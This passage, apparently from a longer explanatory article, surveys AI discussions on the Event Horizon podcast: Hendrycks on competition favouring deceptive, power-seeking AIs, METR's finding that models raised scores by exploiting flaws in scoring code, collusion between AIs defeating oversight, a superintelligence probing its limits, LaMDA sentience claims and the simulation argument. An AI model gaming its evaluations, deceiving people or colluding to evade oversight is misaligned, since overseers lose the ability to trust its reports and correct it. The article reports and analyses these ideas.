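Godier has discussed AI with guests on *Event Horizon* since at least 2019, and more often since ChatGPT appeared. Between March and June 2023, he released one episode on whether ChatGPT would replace people, another on the AI arms race, and a third partly about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, would take over. He gives his own opinions most clearly in a 2026 conversation with Paul Gilster, the writer who runs Centauri Dreams.

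### Controlling AI

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works to reduce society-wide risks from AI. He was the guest on Event Horizon's *Has an AI Arms Race Begun?* in May 2023. The episode description links to a paper he had published that March, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*.

Natural selection needs only a population whose members vary, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of copies. AI systems fit this description because companies build many versions, base new ones on old ones and drop those that fail in the market. Hendrycks argues in the paper that competition between companies and between militaries will favor systems that take over human roles, deceive people and gain power, even if nobody intends to build them.

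Even a small advantage would be enough for less safe systems to become common. Suppose 1% of systems have weaker safeguards, and companies copy them 10% more often than the rest in each round of development because they are cheaper. After about 48 rounds, they would make up half of all systems. Berserkers that copied themselves inaccurately would drift from their purpose in the same way.

Hendrycks returned in September 2025 for an episode on AI deception and escape, arms races, and deterrence. Earlier that year, he wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. They expect that rivals would sabotage any state that made a bid for AI dominance, with measures ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and that this threat could deter all states from trying.

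Some of the deception that Hendrycks warns of has already appeared in tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that recent models sometimes raised their scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring code instead of doing the task as intended, though this is far from planning to replace humanity.

Stephen Wolfram and his collaborator Jonathan Gorard discussed the question *Should We Be Scared of Artificial Intelligence?* in a half-hour episode of Event Horizon. The podcast feed dates it 22 February 2026, but the feed reissues old episodes. The conversation probably took place in 2020, because the episode description refers to Wolfram's project to find a fundamental theory of physics as recently announced. The description also connects understanding the universe with understanding AI.

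One connection is Wolfram's argument in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science* that some processes follow simple rules, yet the only way to learn what they will do is to run them. His best-known example, Rule 30, repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbor's color if it or its right neighbor is black, and otherwise copies its left neighbor. Starting from one black cell, the rule produces a pattern that looks random. Wolfram thinks that finding the color of the middle cell after a million steps requires working through all million.

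If advanced AI is like this, its builders could know every line of its code and still be unable to foresee its behavior. People use "singularity" to mean both that the result is unpredictable and that humans can no longer direct it, but the first doesn't imply the second. In Rule 30, color spreads by at most one cell per step on each side, so after *n* steps the pattern is at most 2*n* + 1 cells wide, however unpredictable its interior. Engineers might likewise limit what a machine can reach without predicting what it will think. But unlike a row of cells, a superintelligence would look for gaps in those limits.

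David Brin, who appeared in a 2022 episode, is more hopeful about competition than Hendrycks is. A forum thread about the conversation, *David Brin on Artificial Intelligence Risks and Competition, Great Filters*, mentions his book *The Transparent Society*, in which he argues that openness and competition are essential for coping with risky technologies.

Hendrycks and Brin disagree about whether cheating gives an AI an advantage. In the example above, corner-cutting systems spread because nobody catches them. If rivals exposed them often enough that companies copied them 10% less than the others, they would shrink from 1% of the population to almost nothing. Brin's remedy therefore depends on competitors being able to see what an AI is doing and having a reason to report it. Deception hides what the AI is doing, and collusion between AIs would remove the reason to report it.

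Brin's remedy would also make the silence harder to explain. A civilization that stayed safe by keeping many independent AIs in balance would have AIs with different goals, and only one would have to start expanding to break the silence.

### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA

Google assigned the engineer Blake Lemoine to check its chatbot LaMDA for prejudice. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient' thinks a chatbot* (2022), he asked it questions that might reveal bias, for example against certain religions. He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, meaning it had its own feelings and experiences.

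Godier interviewed Blake Lemoine for about an hour in 2022. According to the description of Event Horizon's *Is Artificial Sentience Here?*, Lemoine believed that LaMDA was superintelligent as well as sentient, and that humanity had passed the singularity the year before. In a passage quoted in *Blake Lemoine on Artificial Sentience*, a forum thread about the interview, he explained that LaMDA was not superintelligent in any one discipline but was "at an undergraduate level in every analytical discipline". He compared it to a child because its emotional and social intelligence was poor.

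If Lemoine was right that LaMDA had an undergraduate's knowledge of every analytical subject, its knowledge was broader than any human's. But an undergraduate is well short of the best humans in any field, let alone a superintelligence. There was also no sign that LaMDA was improving itself, as a singularity would require.

His evidence for sentience was mainly conversation. In *Is LaMDA Sentient?*, Lemoine (2022) published an exchange that he and a colleague had assembled from several chat sessions, editing some of their own prompts but none of LaMDA's replies. The prompts could still shape the replies, because a language model continues whatever conversation it receives. Early on, the interviewers assumed that LaMDA was sentient and asked whether it would like more people at Google to know. They also discussed a film robot that becomes conscious and tries to convince people of it. According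 to DW's *Google's 'sentient' AI*, this was when LaMDA said it needed to be accepted "as a real person". A model trained on a vast amount of human writing would be likely to produce such a line whether or not it felt anything.

Google denied the claim. A spokesperson told The Washington Post that a team including ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns. The company soon fired him. Fortune (2023) reported that he was still giving interviews about how AI and humanity might best come together.

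Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's research on AI ethics, had warned that people would attribute sentience to such systems. ZDNet's *Sentient?* quotes their concern that the excitement would distract from real problems in AI projects. The neurologist Steven Novella, who also interviewed Lemoine, disagreed with him in *Is AI Sentient Revisited* (2023). He distinguishes intelligence, which even a calculator has in a limited form, from sapience, which involves understanding and wisdom. When Lemoine went public, Brin was also writing about the danger of people attributing sentience to AI. His June 2022 Newsweek article, listed in *DAVID BRIN's podcast interviews and discussions*, dealt with "empathy bots" that pretend to be sapient.

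One listener in the forum thread had doubted Lemoine's story but found him more believable after hearing his interview with Godier. The listener still didn't think LaMDA was sentient, but he was persuaded by Lemoine's point about users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who sincerely believe that their companions are. If enough people feel this way, they may demand legal protection for chatbots, whether or not chatbots experience anything.

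Sentience matters less to the Fermi paradox than it might seem, because an AI could fill the galaxy with self-replicating probes without being sentient, and a sentient AI could stay in its home system.

### The simulation argument

Nick Bostrom, who hopes that Mars is sterile, appeared on Event Horizon in 2022 in the episode *Are We Part of a Simulation?*. The published description is a short biography, but the title refers to an argument he had made almost twenty years earlier. Godier had already devoted an episode to the subject with the futurist Isaac Arthur in August 2019, and his novel *Supermind* involves simulating the universe.

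Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, argues that at least one of three statements is true:

1. Humanity will very probably die out before it reaches a "posthuman" stage, with technology far beyond ours.
2. Almost no posthuman civilization runs many simulations of its own ancestors.
3. We are almost certainly living in a simulation.

The reasoning is a matter of counting. Let *s* be the fraction of civilizations at our stage that become posthuman, and *n* the average number of ancestor simulations that each posthuman civilization runs. If each simulation contains as many people as one real history, the fraction of all people who live in simulations is

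*f* = *sn* / (*sn* + 1)

If one civilization in a thousand becomes posthuman and each of these runs a million simulations, *sn* is 1,000 and about 99.9% of people are simulated. *f* can be small only if *s* or *n* is very small, and these two possibilities are the first two statements.

A filter ahead of us would make *s* small. In the earlier example, where ten billion civilizations reach our stage, hardly more than one can spread visibly. If the others all die out, *s* is about one in ten billion, and if each survivor runs a million simulations, only one person in 10,000 is simulated.

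But a million may be far too few. Bostrom estimates that simulating the minds of everyone who has ever lived would take up to about 10³⁶ operations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second. It could therefore simulate human history a million times a second, or about 3 × 10¹³ times a year. The histories simulated by the single survivor in one year would then outnumber the ten billion failures by more than 3,000 to one. So even a severe filter doesn't make it unlikely that we are simulated, unless the few survivors have little interest in running such simulations.

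Quiet machine civilizations strengthen this point. The lack of visible expansion is evidence that few civilizations spread, but not that few become posthuman and stay at home. A civilization that had gone digital, as in SFcrowsnest's summary of Godier's video, could run enormous numbers of simulations without anyone noticing.

If we are simulated, the empty sky tells us little about real civilizations. Bostrom points out that simulators would need to reproduce distant objects only well enough that the people inside noticed nothing wrong. Leaving out aliens would save work. A simulation would explain the silence, but it would explain a crowded sky just as well, since simulators could have put aliens in.

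### Machines and the Fermi paradox

The journalist George Dvorsky appeared on Event Horizon mainly to talk about Mars. The episode, *Why Humans Will Never Colonize Mars with Gizmodo's George Dvorsky*, came out on 22 August 2019 and was reissued on the podcast feed in January 2026. Dvorsky thinks Mars will remain off limits unless people radically adapt their brains and bodies. According to the episode description, he and Godier also discussed virtual exploration of space and how it relates to the Fermi paradox and superintelligence.

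If Dvorsky is right, the gap between AI and human spaceflight is even longer than Garrett assumes, and a civilization stays on one planet longer while its AI advances. But the obstacles Dvorsky describes are biological, so they don't explain why we haven't found alien machines either.

Godier is less pessimistic about Mars. In Event Horizon's *Alien Probes, the Fermi Paradox, and What We're Missing with Paul Gilster*, he said people would be on Mars by now if they had pursued it from the 1970s. Gilster thought that a commercial venture could probably land an automated factory, but that keeping a crew alive would take a research effort on the scale of Apollo. Both wanted to send robots first.

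In the same conversation, Godier added to what he had told Cain about berserkers in 2019. He first described a friendlier probe, which waits for a civilization to mature and then gives it a record of the last billion years of its planet's natural history. Gilster then brought up berserkers and called the idea scary because it fits everything we know. Godier replied that a probe's first message might be an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that destroys electronics, sent because the probe "doesn't want your artificial generalized intelligence getting out of that planet". The civilization that sent the probes would keep everyone else at a lower level of technology, in what he called "an alien police action scenario".

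Here AI causes the silence without harming its makers. In Godier's suppression hypothesis, a civilization's own AI keeps it at home. In the police scenario, outsiders act before the AI can leave. These outsiders resemble the states in *Superintelligence Strategy* that sabotage a rival's AI project, except that a hidden probe can't deter anyone, because nobody knows about it until it strikes.

The police probe idea fits human survival better than the berserker idea does. If a berserker in the solar system were hunting radio users, it should have attacked decades ago, whereas a police probe could have watched Earth for a billion years without having a reason to act. The police probe idea also leaves no exceptions, because the probes would stop any civilization that developed AGI.

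The scenario has other weaknesses. A pulse sets a civilization back without ending it. If rebuilding took a thousand years, a probe might have to strike the same planet a million times in a billion years and never miss. The police have presumably also spread through the galaxy with advanced machines, so we would still need to explain why we don't see them.

Godier presented the idea as one of many solutions to the paradox. He had counted 140, including variations, up from the 75 he knew of in 2019. He took the growing number as a sign of how little evidence there is to rule any of them out.

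### Godier's own views

Godier asked Gilster for his preferred solution but gave his own first. His gut feeling, which he called "completely unscientific", was that intelligence is very rare and too far away for us to meet. He said technology had appeared only once on Earth, among a great many species, and had taken billions of years. He had taken the same position in the debate with Cain seven years earlier.

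That a technological species evolved only once on Earth is weaker evidence of the step's difficulty than it seems. Such a species starts asking about aliens within a few thousand years, long before evolution could produce a second one, so the first on any planet would find itself alone. Gilster added that a civilization millions of years ago might have left no trace, though he considered this a remote possibility. The billions of years before technology appeared are stronger evidence, but as Hanson's locks illustrate, we can't tell from a long wait how hard a step was.

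Gilster guessed that the galaxy has between one and ten active civilizations, because their technologies tend to limit how long they last. He named AI as one danger, along with nuclear weapons, pandemics and ecological disaster. Godier didn't pursue this, and suggested instead that civilizations may become harder to detect as they advance because they waste less energy. Gilster agreed and added that a culture of machines might leave the bright galaxies to compute in the cold. Moving would gain the machines far less than waiting for the universe to cool, since the background radiation reaches even the emptiest space.

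Godier was struck mostly by how fast AI has advanced. He recalled the physicist Michio Kaku saying, nearly twenty years ago, that AI was less intelligent than a cockroach, and remarked that it had since far surpassed cockroaches and birds. He thought nobody had predicted that art and creative work would be among the first things AI could replace. People have made AI clones of him that he has no way to stop, and he complained that most producers of such videos don't care whether the information is correct.

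He was more enthusiastic about AI in science. Particle accelerators produce so much data that physicists have to discard most of it, and archives of astronomical photographs go back to the nineteenth century. He agreed with Gilster that AI could find things in such collections that people would never have time to look for.

His appearances on other people's shows add little. He was a guest on two episodes of *Mind of Magnus* in July 2025, the second of which included questions from listeners. The episode descriptions mention future technology and alien life but not his views on AI.
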